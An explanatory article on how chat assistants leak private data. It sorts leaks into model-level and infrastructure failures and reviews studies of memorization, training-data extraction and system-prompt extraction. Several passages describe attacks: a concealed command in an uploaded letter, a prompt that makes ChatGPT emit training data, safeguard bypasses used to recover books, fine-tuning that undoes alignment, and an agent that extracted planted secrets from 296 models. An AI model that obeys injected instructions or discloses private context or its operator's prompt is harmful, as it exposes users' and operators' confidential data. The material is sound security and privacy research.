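# Telling model failures from infrastructure failures when a chat assistant leaks private data

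## How a chat assistant handles private text, and the two classes of leak

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a service in which a large language model answers messages that people type or speak. People paste medical letters, contracts, source code and occasionally passwords into these services, and companies connect them to mailboxes and document stores. A confidentiality failure occurs when some of that private text reaches a person who should not have it.

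A leak of private data can start in the model or in the software around it. The model may output something it should have withheld, such as a home address from its training data. Or the software may send data to the wrong person, much as a faulty banking website might show one customer another customer's balance. In that case, the model either plays no part or only repeats what the software gave it. The two kinds of leak can look alike to the user because a stranger's details appear in the chat window in both cases.

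### The path of one message

Take an accountant, Alice, whose firm pays for an assistant, and who asks it to summarise a letter from a client.

Alice's browser holds her message first. It also holds everything the service has sent for the page, such as the titles of her earlier chats, and this often includes data the page doesn't display. Alice can read all of it with a little effort, and so can any browser extension she has allowed to read the page.

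The server then has to establish whose message this is. When Alice logged in, the server gave her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request. The server now looks up the account that goes with that token. The session record contains little private text beyond a name and an email address, but every later step that keeps customers' data separate depends on this lookup. A tenant is a user or organisation, such as Alice's firm, whose data the operator must keep apart from that of others on the same servers. The firm's administrators may have the right to read her chats, depending on the contract, but other firms on the same servers have no such right.

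Next, software assembles the context, the text that the model receives for one request. It has to do this every time because a language model retains nothing between requests. The context contains Alice's message, the client's letter and the earlier turns of the conversation. It usually begins with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the operator that the user does not normally see. SecureFlag, a security training company, also lists descriptions of tools that the model can call and passages retrieved from a knowledge base among the usual contents. Some assistants also insert facts saved from earlier conversations.

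The search program used for retrieval ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. As Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* points out, it has no built-in way to tell which user may see which document. One question can match both a public help page and a confidential personnel file, and the program will return both unless somebody has added a permission check. At this stage, one block of text may therefore combine material that Alice wrote, material she is allowed to read and material she should never see. The operator's engineers can usually inspect all of it.

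The model receives the context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network security firm Versa Networks stresses in *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* that the architecture does not separate instructions from data, because both are tokens in the same stream. The model can therefore follow a sentence in the client's letter that reads like a command. The model's output normally goes back to Alice, but if the model can call tools, part of the output may go to a search engine, a mail server or a program that runs code.

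As the model processes the context, it computes intermediate results for each token. The server saves these in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), one of several caches around the model, so that the model need not process the same text again. With prompt caching, the server also reuses the results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The results are numbers rather than readable text, but the model uses them in place of the text that produced them. If a server attached another customer's KV cache to Alice's request, the model would continue from that customer's conversation.

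Operators therefore have to choose who shares a cache. According to tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026), the open-source serving program vLLM separates tenants' caches only if the operator turns that setting on, and Anthropic moved in early 2026 from one cache per organisation to one for each workspace in an organisation. More ordinary caches, which don't involve the model, hold recent database results such as an account's profile or list of chats.

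A database stores the finished exchange so that Alice can reopen it tomorrow, but more people may read it there than she would guess. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compares the providers' terms as of autumn 2025. Anthropic kept consumer chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for up to five years otherwise. It kept conversations attached to feedback such as a thumbs-up for up to ten years. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default, and it kept conversations that human reviewers had read for three years even if the user deleted them. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's "Temporary Chats" for up to 30 days. In May 2025 a US federal court also ordered OpenAI to preserve chats for a time, including chats that consumers had deleted.

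Logs are records that software keeps of its activity for debugging, billing and detecting abuse. Depending on the settings, a log entry may contain only a time and an account number, or the entire prompt and reply. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators to record who asked, which sources the system consulted and what it returned, and to protect those records because they can leak too. A log that contains full prompts and replies is another copy of the private text, which investigators can use after a leak but which anyone who breaks into the logging system can also read.

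Finally, the text can leave the company. The assistant's operator may rent the model from one firm and its servers from another, and may send usage data to a third for analysis. Connected tools receive whatever the model passes to them. Terms of use can also permit further sharing. Mireshghallah and Li cite xAI's November 2024 policy update, which allowed the company to share X users' data with "third-party collaborators".

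Running the model on Alice's own laptop would remove the outside companies but keep most of the other stops. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested two consumer platforms for local models with four families of openly available models. They put a canary, a unique made-up secret, into each prompt and later searched for it. They recovered prompts from the computer's memory after the model had answered, because the software had made several plain-text copies and not erased them. Wiping memory reduced these traces but did not eliminate them. The desktop programs around the model could also keep prompts in readable form on disk. On 4 July 2026, they also counted 32,723 servers running Ollama, a popular tool for local models, that anyone on the internet could reach.

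### Text in the weights and text in the context

A model's reply has only two sources of private text, and they behave very differently.

The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. They do not change while the model answers questions, and everyone who uses a given version of the model shares them, unless a company has commissioned its own fine-tuned version. Training can leave passages in the weights that the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorization. The software builds a separate context for each request, which the model then processes, so the next customer's request comes with a different context.

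The model computes a probability p(*y* | *x*, θ) for each possible reply *y*, where *x* is the context and θ the weights. The server then picks a reply according to these probabilities, usually with some randomness. There is no other source of information, so if a reply the model actually generated contains a private fact, the fact came from θ or *x*, or the model composed something that happens to be true of a real person.

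Suppose Bob, who works at another firm, typed a sentence this morning, and this afternoon it appears word for word in Alice's window. The sentence is too long for the match to be a coincidence. The model's weights cannot contain it, because developers finish training a model well before they release it. So either some software placed the sentence in Alice's context, or it reached her screen without passing through the model. The model did not fetch it in either case, because it has access to Bob's conversation only through its context, and any tool that could add to that context is software with permissions that somebody set.

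The reach of a leak also depends on where the text is held. Anyone who can send the model a question may be able to extract a passage stored in its weights, and the developer can be certain of removing that passage only by producing new weights. Text in a context is exposed to whoever receives the output of that request, and the exposure ends with the request unless a cache, database or log keeps a copy.

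Text can also move from the context into the weights. Mireshghallah and Li report that in the autumn of 2025 the major providers trained on consumer chats unless users opted out. What Alice types in a consumer account can therefore pass from the context to the conversation database, then to a training set, and then into the weights of a later model. This takes months, which is one reason the age of leaked text matters.

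### Two questions for sorting a leak

Two questions separate the kinds of leak. Would the leak still have happened if the model had never disclosed private text inappropriately? Would it still have happened if the servers had been faultless? "Servers" here means all the software and hardware between the user and the model, including caches, databases, logs and the web interface.

| Would a perfectly discreet model still have leaked? | Would faultless servers still have leaked? | Class of leak |
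|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Infrastructure-level failure |
| No | Yes | Model-level failure |
| No | No | Combined failure |
| Yes | Yes | Disclosure by design |

The scheme is an organising rule and no official standard. Four short cases show how it works.

- **A memorized address.** A user asks about a private person, and the model reproduces that person's home address from its training data. A discreet model would have withheld it. Better servers would have changed nothing, since they delivered the right reply to the right user. This is a model-level failure.
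- **A cache that returns another user's record.** Alice opens her list of chats and finds Bob's, much as some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in March 2023. The model never handled the request, so its discretion is irrelevant, while a correct cache would have prevented the leak. This is an infrastructure-level failure.
- **A hidden instruction that exploits a shared server.** The letter that Alice uploads contains a concealed command. The model obeys it and writes her data to a storage area that another customer can read, because the operator has failed to keep the two customers' areas apart. A model that ignored the command would have stopped the leak, and so would a server that enforced the separation. This is a combined failure.
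- **A shared link found by a search engine.** Alice creates a public link to a conversation for a colleague, and a search engine lists the page. The model had finished its work, and the server published a page that it was built to publish. Alice did not expect strangers to find it. This is disclosure by design, and it can be large: Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 Grok conversations exposed through public links.

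A perfectly discreet model can still leak private text if its context doesn't show that the text should be withheld. If the retrieval software puts Bob's tax return into Alice's context with no name or label on it, the model has no reason to withhold it, and the failure belongs to the infrastructure. If the same document is headed "confidential, for Bob only", a discreet model would refuse to repeat it, so a leak is a failure of both the model and the infrastructure. The classification can therefore depend on a detail of the context that an outsider never sees.

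Likewise, "faultless" means only that the servers do what their builders intended, even if that intention was unwise. An operator who writes a database password into the system prompt has made a poor design choice, but the servers deliver that prompt to the model as planned. If the model then recites the password to a customer, the leak counts as a model-level failure under the rule, even though the sensible repair is to remove the password from the prompt.

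The rule gives a wrong answer when a leak has two sufficient causes. Suppose the model has memorized Bob's address and reveals it to Alice, and a broken cache also shows it to her. Fixing only the model or only the cache would not have prevented the leak, so the answer to both questions is yes and the leak counts as disclosure by design, although nobody designed it. Asking the questions about each route separately solves this, yielding one model-level and one infrastructure-level failure. Stolen passwords are also hard to classify. A thief who logs in as Alice gets her chats from a model and servers that work as built, so the case counts as disclosure by design, which groups it awkwardly with public links.

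### How OWASP and NIST divide the ground

The best-known list of security risks for this kind of software comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose rankings many security teams use as a checklist. Two entries on the list concern leaks, and each groups both classes of leak together.

The broader of them is OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*. Its remedies include removing personal data from training sets, limiting access to data sources, and keeping configuration details out of error messages. Only the first of these affects the model's weights; the other two are changes to ordinary software. In one of its example scenarios, a user receives "another user's personal data", which OWASP attributes to inadequate data sanitization. A cache that returned one user's data to another would produce the same symptom, and a team that assumed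 the cause was poor sanitization could spend months cleaning training data while the cache kept leaking.

Sources disagree about what the entry covers. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, Google's guidance for people who build phone apps, attributes the problem to the model, which reveals training data or details from the user's session because it cannot distinguish public from confidential information. Versa Networks also describes a model sharing data without authorization. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in the trade journal Infosecurity Magazine, attributes the problem to the whole "LLM-integrated system", which exposes data through an unauthorized channel. Only this last definition clearly covers faults that don't involve the model.

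OWASP replaced the 2025 list in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says the new edition is based on thousands of real incidents, and sensitive information disclosure remains in second place. The entry now covers more of the infrastructure. According to Versa Networks, it includes logs, monitoring data, and the timing and length of replies, from which an observer may infer what a conversation contains. The entry is more complete as a result, but it also mixes model failures with infrastructure failures more than before.

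The incident data do not separate the classes either. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, but that category covers both classes, so its count does not show how many leaks came from models and how many from servers.

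The narrower entry, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, comes closer to separating the two classes of leak. OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. If a prompt contains passwords or access rules, the real fault in OWASP's view is that the operator stored secrets in the wrong place and left authorization to the model. OWASP recommends running authorization checks in deterministic software that an auditor can inspect. The 2026 edition renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that users do not see. It still advises operators to assume that people can discover this content.

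Even a leak labeled "system prompt leakage" can be a server fault. In July 2026 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, described a flaw in Open WebUI, a widely used interface for language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the server's routine reply to the browser included the system prompts that administrators had written for every available model. No model took part, yet the advisory cites OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage. A reader who saw only that category might start hardening the model against questions designed to extract its prompt, but the fix was a software update, version 0.8.9. Under the two-question rule the failure is infrastructure-level, because even the most discreet model would not have prevented the leak, while a server that sent ordinary users only the models' names would have.

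*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organizes the subject by type of attack. NIST says it covers evasion attacks (inputs that cause a model to err), poisoning attacks (tampering with what a model learns from) and privacy attacks, and adds misuse for generative AI. According to Cisco, whose staff co-wrote the 2025 update, the previous edition grouped techniques by whether the attacker wants to break a system's availability, corrupt its integrity or compromise privacy.

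Classifying leaks by the attacker's goal is a sound basis for planning a defence, but it groups model failures with server failures. Someone who extracts memorized text from a model and someone who reads another user's conversation through a badly separated cache both want to compromise privacy, yet the two attacks need entirely different countermeasures. The scheme also has no natural place for accidents, such as a cache mixing up two customers' records when nobody is attacking it.

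Mireshghallah and Li come closer to the two-question rule than either body, because their table of privacy incidents has a column for the model's role. When training data leaks, the model serves as a "data-store". When chats leak directly, through a compromised provider or terms that users did not understand, the model is "not directly involved". When data escapes through tools or prompt injection, the model acts as an autonomous agent. In the remaining two categories, a model infers someone's traits from innocent clues or gathers scattered public facts about a person. These harm privacy but are not leaks in the sense used here, because no private text is disclosed.

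The "not directly involved" row still combines a breach at the provider, which is a fault under the rule, with consent that the user never understood, which is disclosure by design. In the authors' review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection against direct chat leakage. Under 8% dealt with all other kinds of leak combined, including leaks through agents.

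### Is the division artificial?

One can object that an assistant is a single product. Alice bought one service, it leaked her client's letter, and it makes no difference to her which component failed. The components also depend on each other in practice. The software selects what the model reads, the model's output affects what the software does, and a combined failure needs both. On this view, sorting leaks into classes is an engineer's habit that lets each department blame the other.

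The objection is right that the operator, who chose the parts, is responsible for all of them and owes a customer the same apology in either case. It is much weaker on repair. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that investigators who treat the whole stack as one trusted component cannot distinguish a failure at the serving interface from text left in memory or saved to disk, and struggle to see where a fix should go. The researchers therefore tested four boundaries separately: the loading of the model file, the lifetime of prompts in memory, storage on disk, and the separation of clients who share a server.

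More than 12 million malformed inputs over 24 hours failed to crash the software that loads model files, but the separation between clients was much weaker. In llama.cpp, a common engine for running models on personal computers, the team found that one logged-in client could restore another's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 trials, across all four model families. Since every model tested leaked at the same 100% rate, the choice of model is evidently not the cause, and further training would not have lowered the rate. The cause was a missing permission check, which a programmer can add.

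To reduce model-level failures, researchers can filter the training data, train the model to withhold certain things, or release a new version. They measure success by the leak rate over many sampled replies, which rarely reaches zero. OWASP cautions that training a model not to reveal its system prompt does not guarantee that it will always comply. A server engineer who repairs a permission check, by contrast, can write a test that either passes or fails, and can often ship the fix the same day.

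The objection still has some force, because server engineers can prevent many model-level leaks by keeping private text out of the context. The 2026 OWASP list recommends this kind of design, and Invicti quotes its advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." A model that never receives Bob's tax return cannot disclose it. Model developers can do little about server leaks, because a server can expose a customer's saved conversation by a route that does not pass through the model.

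## Training data that a model repeats

Memorization causes model-level failures such as the leaked home address, and researchers have measured it since at least 2018. They agree that models store some of their training text, but disagree about how often this harms anyone and which stage of training creates the danger.

### How text gets into the weights

A language model learns by predicting text. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct token would get a higher probability next time. In doing so it reduces a quantity called the loss:

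L(θ) = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, θ)

The sum runs over the tokens *y*ₜ that the model has to predict. θ stands for the weights, and *x* is any text that the model can see but doesn't have to predict. In pretraining, the model has to predict nearly all of the data, which can be trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller, selected dataset, in which *x* is typically a user's message and *y* is the reply that the developer wants.

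Grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict most text well, but not a stranger's phone number. The model's loss on those digits therefore falls only if its weights store them.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this with canaries, the made-up secrets described earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, to sort bank customers' queries. The training data included fictitious customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In one version, the customer's message also contained the code, and the model learned to copy it. When the researchers then hid the code, the model ranked the true one barely better than chance among the 10,000 possibilities, even after 64 repetitions in training. In the other version, the researchers blanked the code out of the message during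 training, and the model typically ranked the true code first by 16 repetitions.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model is more likely to repeat a passage from its training data when the model is larger, the data contains more copies of the passage, or the prompt contains a longer stretch of matching text. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the number of copies, for example, adds about the same amount of memorization. A larger model has more room for details that help predict only one passage. Each extra copy pushes the weights in the same direction again. A longer prompt narrows down which passage comes next. Thousands of documents contain the words "please contact", but perhaps only one contains a particular letterhead in full.

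Models are more likely to repeat text that appears many times in their training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data emitted ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. It also cites evidence that models seldom memorize passages with few copies.

A model can memorize private data even when its developers avoid training it for too long. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Secret Sharer*, using a model too small to hold its 5 MB of training text. They added a single sentence containing a social security number and stopped training when the model performed best on unseen text. Given the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. In a related run, memorization peaked at about the same time as performance on unseen text, so stopping earlier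 would have produced a worse model. However, training passed over this small dataset many times, which seldom happens when large models are pretrained.

### What counts as memorized

Verbatim memorization is the exact reproduction of a passage from the training data. Approximate memorization also includes near-copies. To test for it, a tester counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divides by the length, and counts the output as memorized if the result is below a chosen threshold. The looser test is often better suited to privacy, since an address with "St" in place of "Street" is just as revealing.

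Other definitions depend on what the person writing the prompt knows. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls a training passage extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. It calls a passage discoverable if the model produces it when given the text that preceded it in training. Discoverable memorization is easier to measure, but the test requires that preceding text.

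Earlier work had estimated discoverable memorization at about 1% of the training data for many models, while the best-known attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because outputs were hard to check, so the attacks had recovered much more training data than anyone could confirm.

A model can also exactly match text that it never saw in training. It will repeat almost any sentence that a user asks it to repeat, including one written yesterday. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and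 about 1.8% of passages written after training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorization.

Much personal data is short, so a model can sometimes produce it without having memorized it. For example, a model that produces a correct work email address may have memorized it, or may have combined a name with the employer's usual format.

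Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what someone could extract from it. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of it appearing at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in a newer book by the same author, which is good evidence of memorization. But for a passage at the threshold they used, about 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of success would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Cooper and colleagues would reserve "extractable" for text that has a clearly higher probability than comparable unseen text and is nearly certain to be recovered within a realistic number of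 queries.

### Exposure: scoring a planted secret

A developer who wants to know whether a model stores rare secrets has no list of the real ones to check. In 2018, Carlini and colleagues addressed this by planting fake secrets, called canaries, in the training data and scoring them with a measure they named exposure.

The tester picks a template, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draws a number at random and adds the completed sentence to the training data. After training, the tester computes the model's probability for the sentence with every possible number in it and sorts the results from most to least likely. The canary's position in this list is its rank, and

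exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow 10⁹ numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, the exposure is lower by log₂(1,000), or about 10.0 bits, which leaves about 19.9 bits. An attacker who tried numbers in the model's order would still reach the right one on the thousandth guess, whereas blind guessing would take half a billion guesses on average. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary's rank is random and the median exposure is 1 bit.

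Exposure depends on the number of candidates, so scores from different templates are not comparable. A four-digit code that ranks first has the maximum score of 13.3 bits, but a nine-digit number with the same score would rank 100,000th. Exposure also doesn't measure the probability of a leak. In one of Carlini and colleagues' runs, the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number. But it began with 2, and the most likely first digit after the template was 0, so a user who had the model complete the sentence with the most likely digit at each step would have got a different number.

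Google used the measure on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, so it could suggest a sentence memorized from one user's email to another user. Canaries that appeared once or a few times among a billion sequences showed negligible exposure. Even for canaries inserted 10,000 times, exposure rose only to about 10. Google used the results to limit how much the model could learn from any small group of users.

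A low exposure score is less reassuring than it appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times and varied only when in training the canaries appeared. When the adjustments to the model stayed the same size throughout training, median exposure was 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth of the run and 13.3, the maximum, for those in the last fifth. When the adjustments shrank as training went on, median exposure was 8.8 for the early canaries and 1.3 for the late ones. In a model that reads screenshots, the median exposure of canaries seen once rose from 4.1 to 7.0 when the researchers added other canaries repeated 8 or 16 times. Whether a model stores one customer's account number may therefore depend on what else is in the training set.

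### Extraction from models in public use

Most people use chat models, which developers make by training a base model further to behave as a helpful assistant and to decline certain requests. This extra training is called alignment. Aligned models rarely recite training data when asked in the usual way. Researchers asked whether alignment had removed the memorized text or only made it harder to extract.

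Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2023. They could not see OpenAI's training data, so they merged several public web datasets into a 9-terabyte collection and searched it for the model's outputs. They counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the collection. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after the datasets were compiled, and they doubled that figure to set the threshold.

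ChatGPT appeared safe under a conventional attack, in which only 0.02% of 50 million tokens belonged to copied passages. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made the model stop responding conversationally and produce text like a base model. For $200 in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorized personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They notified OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The new attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

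The 16.9% describes outputs produced under attack, so it doesn't measure the share of normal conversations that leak. The count of passages is almost certainly too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found that 150 were memorized, while checking against the collection had identified only 70.

OpenAI's model was not the only one that repeated training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two new attacks that undo alignment to recover thousands of training examples from proprietary models.

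More recent work has concentrated on books, because researchers can compare the output with a known text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their highest figures for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
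|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. It also shows an extreme case, since most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel usually has far more copies online than a private letter.

Fine-tuning can make a model repeat training text that alignment had suppressed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into prose. Given only summaries, the models then reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other authors, with matching runs of up to 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest matching run was 26 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same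 effect, but training on synthetic stories had little. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had restored the models' access to text stored during pretraining.

The headline result, up to 85–90% of a book, counts every matching run of five words or more across 100 attempts per excerpt. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. In controls with unrelated books, chance matches were well below the measured totals. Longer runs are still stronger evidence, because a match of 460 consecutive words from a novel can't be accidental.

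### Is the risk from pretraining overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that verbatim repetition of pretraining data poses no significant privacy risk, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Developers pretrain on enormous, varied datasets and go through them only a few times, which dilutes the effect of any one page. They worry more about fine-tuning, because it uses less data, repeats it more often and comes last. Fine-tuning data also commonly includes text from users.

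*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a 41-billion-token collection of Portuguese web text, reports a test in which a model was given the first half of documents from its pretraining data. In over 99% of cases, its continuation matched the original for no more than six consecutive words. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ordinary prompts with attacks on three base models. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. When the prompt was the opening of a real training document, 9.0–13.6% did.

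In Barmina and colleagues' tests, however, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4% when the models had no prompt. Most of these long matches were boilerplate, such as software licences, but two of the models also reproduced passages that occurred only once in the training data. Chat models may behave differently, because alignment changes how a model responds.

Mireshghallah and Li supply one of the best counterarguments to their own view. They cite a finding of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a December 2024 crawl of the web. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and such repetition makes memorization likely. Mireshghallah also co-wrote the study of fine-tuning and novels. Its results fit the view that fine-tuning is dangerous, but the text the model produced came from its pretraining data. Even if an aligned model won't recite its pretraining data, a developer may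 be wrong to regard that data as harmless, because a customer's fine-tuning could make the model recite it.

Fine-tuning on user data may not make a model memorize every secret in it. In the bank experiment, the model barely memorized codes that it could copy from the customer's message. If a provider fine-tunes only on replies, a secret that appears in both the message and the reply may therefore leave little trace. Removing the secret from the message but missing it in the reply could make memorization more likely, because the model could no longer copy it. If the provider instead uses whole conversations as pretraining text, the model also has to predict the user's words and may memorize secrets in them.

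Whether a model repeats its training data also depends on the type of training. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of code-writing models in which text memorized during fine-tuning usually survived later training on human preferences. The study found minimal evidence that models memorized the preference data itself. A model may therefore be less likely to repeat a conversation that a provider uses only to learn which of two replies people prefer than one it uses as an example for the model to imitate.

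Mireshghallah and Li are probably right when a person's details appear on only one or two web pages and the worry is about ordinary chat users. Their claim is too broad when many pages repeat the details or an attacker can fine-tune the model. Pretraining data is also mostly public, so a search engine may reveal the same facts, whereas nobody can search for a stranger's chats.

### How a chat could reach another user through training

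Suppose Alice pastes a client's letter into a consumer chat account. Several things have to happen for Bob to receive part of it from a later model's weights.

The provider must first have the right to train on the conversation, which the usual consumer defaults give it unless Alice has opted out. According to Mireshghallah and Li, business customers had stronger protection by default in September 2025. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user rated a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even after opting out.

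The provider must then select the conversation for training, and its filters must miss the private details. The model must also memorize those details well enough to retain them, which is more likely if Alice pasted the same letter into many chats.

There is then a delay before the model is released. Ahmed and colleagues list a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about four months before the date of the version they tested. For GPT-4.1, the gap was about ten months. Fine-tuning data can be more recent than a model's general knowledge, so the delay for chats may be shorter. Finally, Bob must enter a prompt that makes the model repeat the stored text, and the text must get past any output filter.

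Each step is possible, and Smart Compose shows that companies do train on one user's private text and serve the resulting model to others. The extraction studies above recovered web pages and books, and the canary studies recovered planted secrets, but none recovered a real user's chat. That is only modest reassurance, because Nasr and colleagues could confirm a leak only by finding the text in public sources. They would have missed a private conversation even if the model had recited it perfectly. The provider could confirm such a leak by searching its own records for the text or by planting a canary in a chat.

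In 2023, Samsung employees put proprietary company data into ChatGPT, an episode that Mireshghallah and Li list among recent privacy incidents. Samsung lost control of the data when its employees sent it, because OpenAI then held text that Samsung had not meant to share. Under the two-question rule, this was disclosure by design. It is easy to mistake for a leak of memorized training data, but Samsung would have lost control of the data even if no model had memorized any of it.

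If a later version of ChatGPT had recited the same data to a competitor, that would have been a second leak and a model-level failure. It would have required every step between Alice's letter and Bob. The two leaks also call for different precautions. A contract that forbids training on company data keeps that data out of the model's weights, but the provider still receives everything employees type.

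## System prompts and private context that a model discloses

A model can disclose text that was never in its training data if the software has put that text in its context. The best-documented example is the system prompt, which users have been getting chat assistants to reveal for years. A model can disclose a user's own data in the same way, which is usually more serious.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

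The operator has to put the system prompt in the model's context for the model to follow it. Markers label each part of the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, so they cannot stop the model from copying the part labeled "system".

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a web page or document. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, stress that this ranking is a learned behavior and can fail. They cite research in which models inferred the source of a passage from how it sounded rather than from its label.

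Operators often add an instruction to keep the system prompt secret. This makes a leak less likely but rarely impossible. As with memorized text, the chance of a leak grows with the number of attempts. If a model reveals its prompt in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 63%. Someone who changes approach after each refusal may need fewer attempts.

In February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching Bing Chat, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the assistant to reveal its instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained nearly the same text in a different way, and Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. The confirmation mattered because a model asked for its instructions can generate plausible but false ones.

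### How often current models do it

Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem of invented prompts by planting a secret themselves. They tested 363 models offered through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher for most of the campaign, then messaged each model as an ordinary user to try to obtain the string. An attempt counted as a success only if a reply contained the exact string.

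The agent succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. Excluding those, the agent's success rate was 86%.

The remaining 50 include many of the newest models from the largest companies. The agent failed with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, every version of OpenAI's GPT-6 in the catalog, and xAI's Grok 4.7. It succeeded with slightly older models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5. The resistance of the 50 seems real, because the agent succeeded only once more in over 2,000 further conversations, mostly with these models. But newer models were not always more resistant. The agent failed with the original GPT-5 but succeeded with the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

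The 82% is the share of models that gave up the string at least once under determined attack, not the chance that a model will reveal its prompt to a curious customer. The string was also meaningless, and Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might guard the same 16 characters more carefully if the prompt called them a database password. But ordinary instructions that the model has not been told to keep secret should be easier to obtain than a string it has been told to protect.

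*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) used a much gentler test and found the opposite result: eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number in their context. The researchers' decoding programs could still detect statistical traces of the number in the models' other output. Stronger models showed more of the pattern used as a sign of leakage, although this correlation lost statistical significance if either of two models was left out. A model can therefore pass a test that looks for the secret in its replies and still reveal something about it.

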